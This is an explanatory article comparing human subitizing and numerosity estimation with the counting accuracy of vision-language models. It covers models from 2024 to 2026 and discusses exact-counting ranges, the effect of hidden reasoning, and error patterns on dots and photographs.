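# Subitizing limits and counting failures in vision-language models

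## How people judge number and how a vision-language model reports one

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. One of the simplest questions a user can ask it is how many objects an image contains. The vision-language models of 2023 and 2024, and many open models since, count three or four objects almost without error but become unreliable soon after that. Newer models differ widely. In tests from October 2026, the largest number of dots that a model could count reliably ranged from 3 to about 150.

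People who get only a glance at a display also start to make mistakes at around five objects. This similarity has led researchers to describe models in terms that psychologists developed for human vision. For example, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *Counting Circuits* that open models show a human-like pattern, giving precise answers for small numbers and noisy estimates for larger ones. Whether the similarity extends beyond this pattern depends on what produces it in each case. People have several ways of arriving at a number, and the way a vision-language model works does not obviously resemble any of them.

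### Subitizing, estimation and counting

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons published an experiment in which he judged, at a single glance, how many beans had fallen into a box. *Aging and Visual Counting* recounts that he made no mistakes with up to four beans. Above four, his judgments were close to correct on average, but individual judgments varied, with errors of about 12% of the number of beans.

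Psychologists call the number of items in a display its numerosity, and the fast, nearly errorless recognition of up to about four items subitizing (from the Latin for "sudden"). They do not quite agree on its upper limit. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* lists proposals of three, four and six items, with most of the recent ones at three or four.

For a larger display, people with enough time can count serially, which is slow but usually accurate. They move their attention from item to item while going through the number words. Without enough time, they have to estimate, which is quick but inexact. Psychologists attribute estimation to the approximate number system, which people share with many animals and whose errors grow with the number of items.

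Researchers use response times to distinguish subitizing from counting. Trick and Pylyshyn (1994), in *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, report that each additional item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds to the response time within the subitizing range and 250 to 350 milliseconds beyond it. Researchers traditionally fit two straight lines to such data. From the shallow line they infer that the visual system takes in the items all at once, and from the steep line that people attend to them one by one.

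A characteristic that distinguishes estimation is scalar variability, in which the spread of a person's estimates grows in proportion to their mean. It is one form of what psychologists call Weber's law. The Weber fraction is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the number estimated, so a smaller fraction means more precise estimates. If Jevons's figure of 0.12 serves as the Weber fraction, repeated estimates have a standard deviation of 3 for 25 dots, 6 for 50 dots, and 12 for 100 dots.

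The same figure also predicts how often exact answers will be right. If the estimates follow a normal distribution and the person rounds each to the nearest whole number, the answer is right about 96 percent of the time for two dots, 84 percent for three, 70 percent for four, 60 percent for five and 45 percent for seven. Accuracy falls gradually, so Weber's law alone does not predict an abrupt change at four.

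### Why the break comes near four

Subitizing might still be just estimation at numbers so small that the errors round away, perhaps with a smaller Weber fraction than Jevons's. Revkin, Piazza and colleagues tested this idea directly in *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (2008). If Weber's law holds for all numbers, how easily people can tell two numbers apart depends only on their ratio, so telling 10 dots from 20 should be as easy as telling 1 from 2. The researchers had eighteen adults name the number of dots in displays of 1 to 8 and, in separate blocks, in displays of 10, 20 and so on up to 80. A visual mask followed each display, and participants had to answer within a second, which left no time to count. Because people have far more practice with small numbers, the researchers trained the participants on both tasks and corrected them after each wrong answer.

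In the small task, participants made essentially no errors with 1 to 4 dots, but errors rose steeply from 5. In the large task, which used tens, errors were already frequent at 20 and 30. The standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean, which Revkin and colleagues call the variation coefficient, averaged 0.05 in the small task and 0.23 in the large one. People who were better at telling large sets apart were also better at naming 5, 6 and 7 dots, but had no advantage with 1 to 4, where almost everyone was already near perfect. The experimenters used the response times to estimate an average subitizing range of 4.38 items.

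Revkin and colleagues concluded that people have a dedicated mechanism for small sets. In this two-system account, one system tracks a few individual objects and another estimates larger quantities. Trick and Pylyshyn had already proposed a mechanism for the small-number system. Early in visual processing, before the visual system binds an object's colour, shape and place together, it attaches something like a pointer to each object. This step, called individuation, represents each object as a separate item. In their account, only about four pointers are available, so viewers must move their attention serially around larger displays, which explains the jump in response time. Studies of infants also support the two-system account. Babies can tell small sets apart when both hold fewer than about three items, but perform at chance when one of the sets exceeds that limit, even at ratios they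 handle well when both sets are large.

The main rival to the pointer proposal is the single-system account of Samuel Cheyette and Steven Piantadosi, who derive both regimes from one process with a limited supply of information. In *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024) point out that the pointer proposal doesn't explain how people estimate large sets so quickly. The mathematics in the 2020 version of the single-system account is short enough to follow.

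It starts from the observation that people need small numbers far more often than large ones. The probability $P(n)$ of needing the number $n$ falls roughly as $1/n^2$. When $n$ objects appear, the visual system forms a distribution $Q(k \mid n)$ over possible internal estimates $k$. The best system is the one with the smallest average squared error, subject to a budget: for no $n$ may $Q$ differ from $P$ by more than a fixed number of bits (in the sense of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The solution is

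$$Q(k \mid n) \propto P(k)\,\exp\left(-\frac{P(n)}{\lambda_n}(n-k)^2\right),$$

where $\lambda_n$ takes whatever value keeps the system within its budget. For large $n$ this is roughly a bell curve around the true number, with a width that grows about in proportion to $n$. That is scalar variability, and nobody had to assume it.

Exactness for small numbers follows from the same information limit. Identifying $n$ with certainty takes $\log_2(1/P(n))$ bits, which under the $1/n^2$ rule is about 0.7 bits for one object, 2.7 for two, 3.9 for three, 4.7 for four and 6.3 for seven. A system with a little over four bits can be certain up to three and nearly certain at four, but its judgments of larger numbers must be approximate. In the experiments behind the 2020 version, participants saw 1 to 15 dots for between 40 and 640 milliseconds, and the fitted limit averaged 4.2 bits. At the shortest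 exposures they made errors even on small sets. A fixed stock of four pointers doesn't easily explain these errors, although pointers may take time to attach.

The 2024 version places the limit on memory for locations instead of on number. Its model is built only to remember which cells of a 7 by 7 grid contain an object, and its estimate of the number comes from adding up its estimates for the cells. Cheyette and colleagues tested 100 people on both memory for locations and number estimation. Scores on the location test strongly predicted scores on the number test, and the capacities fitted separately to the two tests were numerically indistinguishable. On this evidence, the human break near four may be a limit on keeping track of where things are.

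Revkin's experiment rules out estimation by Weber's law alone, but it does not decide between the two accounts, because the single-system account also predicts more precision for small sets than Weber's law allows. Other evidence is mixed. Cai, Hofstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges*, used high-resolution brain scans and found that neural populations tuned to small and large numbers form a continuum within the same maps. Fornaciai and Park (2017), in *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*, recorded electrical brain activity and found evidence for separate mechanisms. They also describe a further regime, for displays so crowded that single items merge into a texture, in which the smallest difference people can detect grows only with the square root of the number.

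Experiments on attention have not settled it either. Burr, Turi and Anobile (2010), in *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources*, gave viewers a second task to occupy their attention, and report that subitizing depends on attention in a way that estimation does not. This suggests a difference in kind between the two, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that pointers attach before attention is engaged. *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation* also reports effects of attentional load and presents them as evidence against a pre-attentive mechanism for small sets.

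A break near four in a model's accuracy is therefore compatible with both a dedicated small-number mechanism and a single process that runs short of capacity. A century of human performance curves has not been enough to decide between the two.

### Seven dots through a vision-language model

Che and colleagues tested models on very plain images, which make it easy to follow how a model gets from image to answer. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, might be given an image of seven small black dots on a white canvas of 336 by 336 pixels.

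The model first cuts the canvas into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels on a side. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The vision encoder, a neural network with many layers, then mixes information between these vectors, so the vector for a blank patch can include information about a nearby dot.

Next the model joins the vectors of each block of four neighbouring patches, and a small two-layer network compresses each group into a single vector of the length that the language part of the model uses. This produces 144 visual tokens here. Che and colleagues placed each dot in the middle of a 28-pixel cell, exactly the area one token covers, so seven tokens each cover one dot and the other 137 cover blank canvas. Objects in photographs do not line up with tokens this neatly. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, does not merge its patches and would pass on all 576.

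The visual tokens then join the text tokens of the question in one long sequence, and the language decoder reads it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the decoder has 28 layers, each with 28 attention heads. An attention head updates the vector at one position by taking a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V.$$

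Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ (the queries, keys and values) are three sets of vectors that the head computes from the sequence. The product $QK^\top$ scores how relevant each position is to every other, $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and the mask $M$ blocks later positions. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses these weights to average the vectors in $V$.

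After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each of 152,064 vocabulary entries. If the correct answer is 7, the entry for "7" should score highest. A number with several digits may take several such steps. Training may well teach a model that 6 and 8 are close to 7, but the output step treats number words like any other labels, so the design doesn't guarantee that a wrong answer will be close to the right one.

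A vision-language model has no built-in tally or list of objects, so if it keeps anything of the kind, it learned to do so in training. Researchers look for such a record with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, and with activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another image to see whether the answer changes.

### Answering at once and answering after reasoning

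Che and colleagues worded their question so that the first token the model generates is the count, which means the whole answer comes from a single pass through the network. For a given image size and question, that pass uses the same layers and essentially the same amount of arithmetic for two dots as for nine. Any difference in timing would reflect the hardware and how busy it is rather than the number of dots, so the model has no response time in the psychologist's sense. Response time is the measurement that most clearly separates subitizing from counting in people. Without it, the comparison has to rest on accuracy, the pattern of errors and what researchers can find inside the network.

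Many models can also write out reasoning before they answer. Each token they generate joins the sequence, and the decoder runs again to produce the next one. The model can go through the dots row by row and write down a running total. This is much closer to human serial counting, because the text holds the total from one step to the next. The amount of text can grow with the number of objects, but it is a poor stand-in for response time because a wordy model may write a lot about only a few dots.

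Some products hide a model's reasoning and show only the final answer, so a user who sees "7" learns little about how the model reached it. Telling the model to answer with only a number may shorten the visible answer without turning off the hidden reasoning. Revkin and colleagues used a mask and a one-second deadline to stop people from counting. The nearest equivalent for a model is to disable reasoning and require the number immediately. The conditions still differ, because the mask cuts off a person's view after a moment, while the decoder has access to the visual tokens throughout the pass.

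### Measuring how good the answers are

Studies of counting mostly report three measures. For $N$ images, let $y_i$ be the true number of objects in image $i$ and $p_i$ the model's answer. Exact accuracy is the share of images for which $p_i = y_i$. Off-by-one accuracy is the share for which $p_i$ differs from $y_i$ by at most one. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - y_i|.$$

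Suppose a model sees five images of seven dots and answers 7, 7, 6, 8 and 12. Its exact accuracy is 40 percent, its off-by-one accuracy is 80 percent, and its mean absolute error is 1.4. Most of that error comes from the answer of 12.

The measures can disagree in informative ways, as some of the scores of Che and colleagues on images of one to ten objects show:

| Model and images | Exact accuracy | Mean absolute error | Off-by-one accuracy |
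|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, black dots | 76.1% | 0.25 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, computer-generated photographs | 73.5% | 0.79 | 91.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, black dots | 24.1% | 4.46 | 39.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is exactly right about equally often on dots and on photographs, but its average miss is three times as large on the photographs. Scoring rules also affect the average error. Che and colleagues record a reply without a usable number as −1, so a vague reply to an image of seven dots adds an error of eight. LLaVA's mean error of 4.46 could therefore come from bad counts, unusable replies or both.

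Averages over a range of numbers also hide the break itself. Suppose an estimator follows Weber's law even for small sets, with a Weber fraction of 0.08. On images spread evenly from one to ten dots, with the same normal distribution and rounding as before, it would be exactly right about 75 percent of the time and within one about 99 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on dots are close to this, at 76 and 96 percent. Distinguishing a model with a sharp break from one whose precision fades gradually requires measuring accuracy at each number separately.

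## Accuracy measured against the number of objects

### The drop after five in the models of 2024

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, plotted accuracy against the number of objects for four leading proprietary models of the time: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Their images held between 1 and 20 objects, either flat coloured shapes or rendered 3D solids. Accuracy pooled over the four models was very high for one to five objects and dropped sharply from six onwards. The open model LLaVA-1.5 did much worse than these four. Campbell and colleagues called the limit of about five strikingly similar to the human subitizing limit.

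They also asked four text-to-image systems, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion Ultra, for pictures of 1 to 10 animals or items of food, and had people count the objects in each picture. These systems also did well up to about five objects and badly beyond that.

The models' task was less like a human glance than it appears, because Campbell and colleagues told the models to describe each object before giving the total. The models could have counted their own descriptions, whereas people in subitizing experiments get no time to count. A wrong total for eight objects might come from a description that missed one, or from a total that didn't match a correct description, and both errors look the same on an accuracy curve. Accuracy also depended on how varied the objects were, so the number of objects alone did not set the limit.

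Images with few objects can also be hard for models to count. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested counting with overlapping circles and with only two to five nested squares whose edges did not touch. Campbell and colleagues cite it among the works that found that models count poorly.

### Exact-counting ranges in October 2026

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much finer test of nine newer models. Its main images show black dots on a white 768 by 768 pixel canvas. They cover every number of dots from 1 to 10, then 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Each number has twelve images: four with the dots near the points of a regular grid, four with the dots placed at random and four with the dots in clusters. The prompt asks how many dots there are and tells the model to reply with only the number on a single line. Two models still had accuracy at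 or near 80 percent at 60 dots, so the researchers also tested those two on 30 images with 80 to 200 dots.

They summarise each curve by a single figure, the exact-counting range or $R_{80}$. Let $a_n$ be the share of images with $n$ dots for which the model gives exactly the right answer. With a dozen images per number, $a_n$ jumps around by chance, so they first fit a curve that can only stay level or fall as $n$ grows. In its usual least-squares form, this isotonic fit is the sequence $f_n$ that solves

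$$\min_f \sum_n w_n\,(a_n - f_n)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f_n \ge f_m \text{ whenever } n < m,$$

where $w_n$ is the number of images with $n$ dots. $R_{80}$ is then the largest tested $n$ for which $f_n$ is at least 0.8.

Suppose a model scores 100 percent on every number up to 5, then 75 percent at 6, 100 percent at 7 and 50 percent at 8. The fit can't rise from 6 to 7, so it gives both the average, 87.5 percent, and $R_{80}$ is 7. If the model had scored 50 percent at 6 instead, the average would be 75 percent and $R_{80}$ would be 5, despite the perfect score at 7. So one bad result at a small number can reduce the range a lot.

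The table gives the range for all nine models, with 95 percent intervals that Jia and colleagues obtained by repeatedly resampling the images at each number of objects. The last column gives exact accuracy on the 50 dot images that every model saw, some of which have mixed shapes, distractors, or crowded or tiny dots.

| Model | $R_{80}$ | 95% interval | Exact accuracy, shared dot images |
|---|---|---|---|
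| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 3 to 20 | 66% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 6 to 15 | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 6 to 7 | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 6 to 9 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 4 to 9 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 3 to 12 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 6 to 50 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 50 to 200 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100 to 200 | 100% |

Jia and colleagues report that all nine models score at or near 100% on images with up to four dots. Six of them lose reliability between 3 and 7 dots, roughly in line with the 2024 curve, while two Gemini models remain reliable up to 150. The generalization that vision-language models break down at five or six objects no longer holds, at least for plain dots.

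Some of the individual figures are uncertain because, to save money, the researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and the two Grok models on only some of the numbers, with four images for each. One mistake in four gives 75 percent, which is below the threshold unless the result at a neighbouring number raises the fitted accuracy. Grok 4.20's range of 3 means that its fitted accuracy dropped below 80 percent at the next number tested, which may not have been 4. Its interval extends to 20, and it was right more often than five of the other models on the shared dot images, so it seems to count erratically rather than only up to three. The interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is wide for a similar reason, a dip in accuracy at one number in the middle of the main set.

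The high end of the table says something about mechanism. Take the rounding estimator from the previous section. It is exactly right at least 80 percent of the time only while the standard deviation of its estimates stays below 0.39 objects. For a Weber fraction of $w$, that gives

$$R_{80} \approx \frac{0.39}{w}.$$

Jevons's Weber fraction of 0.12 yields a range of 3. A range of 6 needs a Weber fraction of about 0.06, and a range of 20 needs 0.02. A range of 150 needs 0.0026, which is about 46 times more precise than Jevons. A model is very unlikely to reach that precision by estimating, so the two strongest Gemini models probably have some way of distinguishing individual dots when shown 150 of them.

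The same calculation can't identify the mechanism behind a range of 6 or 7. An estimator about twice as precise as Jevons would produce that range, and so would a mechanism that can track only six or seven objects. $R_{80}$ discards the shape of the accuracy curve on either side of the threshold, and even the full curve only records whether each answer was right. Distinguishing between the two mechanisms requires the size and direction of the errors.

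### Choosing from a list

The answer format also affects the result. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models synthetic images of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures and asked them to choose the number from a list of options. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 84 percent of the time, but it has an $R_{80}$ of 6 when it has to produce the number itself.

The two results are compatible because the test used only twelve numbers: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. Random guessing scores 8.3 percent, or one in twelve, which is consistent with all twelve being offered as answers. When the image shows 29 objects, the nearest alternatives are 18 and 46, so a rough estimate is usually enough to rule them out. An estimator with Jevons's Weber fraction that picked the option closest to its estimate would choose 29 about 94 percent of the time. The same estimator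 would be right about 11 percent of the time if it had to state the exact number without options.

A high score on such a list is therefore evidence of a usable sense of quantity, but only weak evidence of exact counting. The scores are still useful for comparing models. On the same images, InternVL3-1B scored 16 percent, LLaVA-1.5-7B 27 percent and InternVL3-8B 77 percent. Fu and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for far more of the variation in accuracy than the visual conditions did, which is consistent with the wide spread of ranges on dot arrays. They also asked the question in open form, but published no accuracy figures because some replies were cut off before they reached a number.

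### Hidden reasoning behind a one-line answer

Jia and colleagues set the reasoning effort to low, but most of the nine models still generated hidden reasoning tokens before giving their one-line answers. According to the provider's records, the median over all images was 122 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 128 for GPT-5 mini, 480 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 482 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1,894 for Grok 4.20. Claude Sonnet 5 generated hidden tokens in 10 percent of its replies and Grok 4.5 in 42 percent. The two Qwen models generated none.

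Gemini 3.7 Flash used more reasoning tokens as the number of dots grew. Its median was 1,720 tokens on images with 40 or more dots and 3,146 on images with 150. At 150 dots, that is about 21 tokens per dot, enough to write something about each one. Flash-Lite stayed at about 120 tokens even with 40 to 60 dots. That is two or three tokens per dot, hardly enough to record each dot's position. The reasoning is hidden, so these counts show only what each model had room to write.

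So the two models with ranges of 150 may well have been counting serially before they answered. However, more reasoning doesn't always produce a longer range, since Grok 4.20 generated the most tokens and has the shortest range in the table.

To measure the effect of hidden reasoning, the researchers repeated the test with it switched off where the provider allowed this. GPT-5 mini did clearly worse without it. Its range fell from 7 to 2, and its accuracy on dots fell from 58 to 38 percent. Its accuracy on dots and photographs combined fell by 9.4 percentage points, with an interval of 5 to 13. However, its accuracy on photographs of 8 to 80 objects rose from 12 to 19 percent.

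Flash-Lite's range fell from 7 to 4, but its accuracy on dots rose from 53 to 60 percent. This can happen because $R_{80}$ depends on where the fitted curve first drops below the threshold, so a few extra mistakes at five or six dots can lower it even when answers on large arrays improve. The fall to 4 may also be due to chance, since the original interval for Flash-Lite's range was 4 to 9.

The most important open question is what range Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have in a single pass. It can't be answered from these data because the provider does not allow users to turn reasoning off for either model. At the lowest setting it accepts, Gemini 3.7 Flash still generated a median of 500 hidden tokens, no fewer than before. Its range fell from 150 to 120 in that run, but the drop can't be attributed to reasoning because the amount of reasoning hardly changed.

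Four models answered without any hidden reasoning, either by default or with the setting switched off. Their ranges were 2 (GPT-5 mini), 4 (Flash-Lite), 6 (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 7 (Qwen3-VL-32B). These ranges are the appropriate ones to compare with human subitizing, and they are much closer to it than the headline range of 3 to 150 suggests. Claude Sonnet 5 might be an exception, since it has a range of 20 and rarely reasoned before answering. But it used a median of 248 tokens on images with 40 or more dots, so it did reason about most of the large arrays, and its range is very uncertain, with an interval of 6 to 50.

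*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) reports a similar result on other material. It tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on a broad counting benchmark, with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy at every size, by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from better arithmetic rather than better counting, because the benchmark includes questions that ask for sums and differences between groups of objects.

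### Photographs

Black dots on white are about as easy as counting gets for a model, since it is clear what counts as a dot and where each one ends. Jia and colleagues also used two sets of photographs. PixMo-Count images show 2 to 10 objects, and people have verified the counts. FSC-147 scenes are denser, and the ones used in this study contain 8 to 80 objects, each marked by an annotator. For the images that all nine models saw, exact accuracy ranged from 59 to 92 percent on PixMo-Count and from 11 to 52 percent on FSC-147.

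The next table breaks the scores down by the number of objects. The PixMo-Count columns average the published scores for three neighbouring numbers.

| Model | PixMo 2–4 | PixMo 5–7 | PixMo 8–10 | FSC 8–15 | FSC 16–25 | FSC 26–40 | FSC 41–60 | FSC 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88 | 67 | 43 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87 | 70 | 52 | 60 | 27.5 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 |
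| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 62 | 70 | 42.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87 | 72 | 48 | 35 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77 | 80 | 67 | 40 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 83 | 53 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 83 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 40 | 45 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92 | 87 | 92 | 70 | 70 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

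Accuracy on photographs broadly falls as the number of objects rises. The two models that maintain 80 percent accuracy on up to 150 dots are still the best, but they are already below 80 percent on photographs with 8 to 15 objects and fall to about 20 percent on those with 61 to 80.

A limit on how many objects a model can handle doesn't explain all of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro miscounted two of its ten photographs of four objects, but none of its thirty photographs of eight, nine or ten. All nine models can count four dots, yet they scored between 60 and 90 percent on photographs of four objects. These mistakes probably have more to do with deciding what to count, since a photograph may include a reflection, a toy version of the object or one that is half out of the frame.

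The size of some errors on FSC-147 suggests the same thing. On photographs with 8 to 15 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro counted exactly right three quarters of the time, yet its mean absolute error was 3.5. Its average error on the remaining quarter was therefore about 14, even though those photographs contain at most 15 of the objects to be counted. Losing track of one or two objects wouldn't produce errors that large. Either a few of the model's answers were wildly wrong, or the model and the annotator counted different things.

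Several models also become less accurate at six or seven objects on PixMo-Count and recover at eight to ten. Flash-Lite scores 50 percent at seven and 75 percent at nine. Jia and colleagues suggest from this pattern that models may recognise familiar arrangements in small photographed sets instead of counting the objects. PixMo-Count has at most 20 photographs for each number, so the standard error of a score near 50 percent is about 11 points, and the dips could easily be noise.

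Deng, Qiao and Wan tried to remove ambiguity by dropping images with vague questions or unclear evidence and having people check every remaining item. Their basic counting task has 182 photographs with up to 20 objects, none of them very small or very large in the frame. Other tasks use aerial photographs, objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, or objects that largely hide one another. They found existing crowd photographs too ambiguous to verify, so the dense-scene column reports results on generated canvases crowded with symbols instead. The table gives exact accuracy in percent for four of the open models they tested.

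| Model | Basic photographs | Aerial | Small objects | Heavy occlusion | Dense symbols (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 66.5 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0 | 22.0 | 32.7 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 68.8 | 40.6 | 61.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.7 | 78.0 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 5.0 |

The best model on the basic task, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reached 92.9 percent. Accuracy on aerial photographs improved especially fast, from 22 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B to 71.6 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model from the next generation. Results on open models from even a year earlier poorly predict what their successors can do.

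Dense symbols were hard for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 49 percent accuracy, and most of the open models stayed below 10 percent. Their average errors were between 32 and 50 symbols, which the researchers describe as a third to a half of the true number, so a typical canvas must have held around 100 symbols. On plain dots, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a range of 150. The two tests used different images and model settings, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause, but it shows that an $R_{80}$ measured on well-separated discs does not carry over to crowded symbols.

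The benchmark also tests zero, which dot arrays leave out, through 250 questions about objects that do not appear in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered zero 96.4 percent of the time. Although it is strong on large numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2 percent, the lowest of any model tested. Deng, Qiao and Wan suggest that training for detailed description makes a model too ready to report that it has found something, though they did not test this.

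### When the number and the size of the view change together

Aerial photographs can test models on real scenes with widely varying numbers of objects. In *GeoScope*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut square pieces out of aerial images in which annotators had already marked every car, truck, ship and storage tank. They asked eight open models how many objects of one kind each piece contained. There were 60 pieces in each of eight groups, which ranged from one or two objects to more than 160.

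Their measure is the average signed relative error, $(\hat{n} - N)/N$, where $N$ is the true number and $\hat{n}$ is the model's answer. It measures whether a model tends to overcount or undercount, not how often it is exactly right. A model that is one too high on half of the images and one too low on the other half would have an average error of about zero without ever being right.

By this measure, Qwen3-VL-8B stays within 15 percent of the true count for up to 5 objects. Beyond that it undercounts by more and more, reaching 57 percent when there are more than 160 objects. Most of the other models also start to undercount by more than 20 percent at 6 to 10 objects. Qwen3-VL-2B does so at 3 to 5, and the two InternVL3.5 models only beyond 40, though they overcount small sets. Deng, Jiang and colleagues define a model's counting horizon as the number up to which it counts with little bias,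 and put it at about 5 for most of the models.

That figure averages over very different views, so it does not clearly add to the evidence for a break near five. Pieces with more objects were usually also larger, so the model had to find more objects in a wider scene. When the researchers separated object count from piece size, the break moved. In pieces 256 pixels wide, which they enlarged threefold, Qwen3-VL-8B stayed within 21 percent up to 160 objects. In pieces 2,048 pixels wide, shown at their original resolution, it fell short at every number, including one or two.

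The point at which large undercounts began also varied with the source of the images. For cars in a second aerial collection, Qwen3-VL-8B fell short by more than 20 percent only beyond 20 objects, and for ships in a third only beyond 160. On drone photographs, where objects cover more pixels, it stayed within 15 percent up to 40 objects. On the same photographs shrunk threefold, it undercounted at every number of objects and fell more than 20 percent short beyond 20. Shrinking the photographs didn't change the number of objects, so in these images the point at which large undercounts began depended on the detail available to the model as well as the number of objects.

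## Error patterns compared with human estimation

An accuracy curve that stays close to 100 percent up to four objects and then falls seems to call for two mechanisms, an exact one for small sets and a rough one for everything larger. But the rounding estimator from the earlier sections can produce much the same curve on its own. With a Weber fraction of $w$, its estimates of $n$ objects have a standard deviation of $wn$, and its answer is right whenever the estimate misses by less than half an object, so

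$$P(\text{exact}) = P\left(|Z| < \frac{0.5}{wn}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Two Weber fractions give very different curves:

| Number of objects | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers, $w = 0.05$ | 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 79% | 68% |
| Exact answers, $w = 0.15$ | 90% | 60% | 50% | 42% | 32% | 26% |

With $w = 0.05$, the estimator makes almost no mistakes on displays of up to four objects and clearly more on displays of six or more, although its method does not change at five. With $w = 0.15$, a standard figure for human estimation, it would get one in ten displays of two objects wrong, far more than people do.

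The formula also limits how abruptly accuracy can fall. For any value of $w$, $n$ must increase by a factor of about 3.8 for accuracy to drop from 99 percent to 50 percent. An estimator that is 99 percent accurate at four objects is therefore still about 50 percent accurate at 15. If a model fell from 99 percent at four to 50 percent at six, no single Weber fraction could fit it. That would rule out plain Weber's law but, as with people, would not show whether a separate mechanism handles small sets.

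The size of the errors provides further evidence because it can differ between systems with nearly identical accuracy up to four objects. At eight objects, the estimator with $w = 0.05$ is wrong 21 percent of the time, and practically all of its wrong answers are 7 or 9. A system that tracks up to four objects exactly and estimates larger sets with $w = 0.15$ misses by two or more 21 percent of the time at eight objects.

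Researchers can adapt Revkin and colleagues' comparison of small and large sets in people to models by fitting the Weber fraction $w$ to a model's answers for, say, 10 to 20 objects and using it to predict the model's accuracy for 1 to 4. A human-like estimator should also give answers whose spread grows in proportion to their mean, and it should respond similarly whether the objects are apples or dots.

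### Whether the spread grows with the number

In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) tested four models for this proportional growth, the scalar variability of human estimates. They used 50 images for each number from 1 to 10 and each kind of object: apples, people, butterflies, coloured dots and "fast cards", which are regularly spaced clip-art pictures like those used to test young children. ViLT and BLIP-2 were small systems for answering questions about images, and GPT-4V and Gemini were the leading proprietary models of the time.

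For each model and kind of object, the researchers computed the mean answer $\mu(n)$ and the standard error $SE(n)$ at each number, and fitted a straight line to their logarithms:

$$\log SE(n) = \alpha + \beta \log \mu(n).$$

If the spread is proportional to the mean, the slope $\beta$ is 1. A different slope means the spread grows faster or more slowly than the mean, and a poor fit means it follows no such trend. The researchers left out small numbers on which a model made no errors, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

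| Model | Apples | People | Butterflies | Dots | Fast cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | poor fit | 1.11 | 1.14 | poor fit | 1.37* |
| BLIP-2 | poor fit | poor fit | poor fit | poor fit | poor fit |
| GPT-4V | poor fit | 0.98 | 1.07 | 0.73* | 1.23 |
| Gemini | poor fit | 0.62* | poor fit | poor fit | poor fit |

An asterisk marks a slope that differs significantly from 1. BLIP-2's slopes differ significantly from 1 for every kind of object. Gemini's do for four kinds, and its slope for the fifth is too shallow. GPT-4V comes closest to the human pattern, with three slopes compatible with 1. ViLT has two such slopes, but it was right on only 28 percent of images and made mistakes with one and two objects, so a slope near 1 does not show that a model has a good number sense.

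Testolin and colleagues ran the same analysis on three image generators, asking each to draw a given number of objects. DALL-E 3 had slopes between 0.85 and 1.10 for all four kinds of object tested, none significantly different from 1. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion gave mixed results. DALL-E 3 made a few errors even when asked for four objects or fewer, so it followed Weber's law for larger sets but lacked human exactness for small ones.

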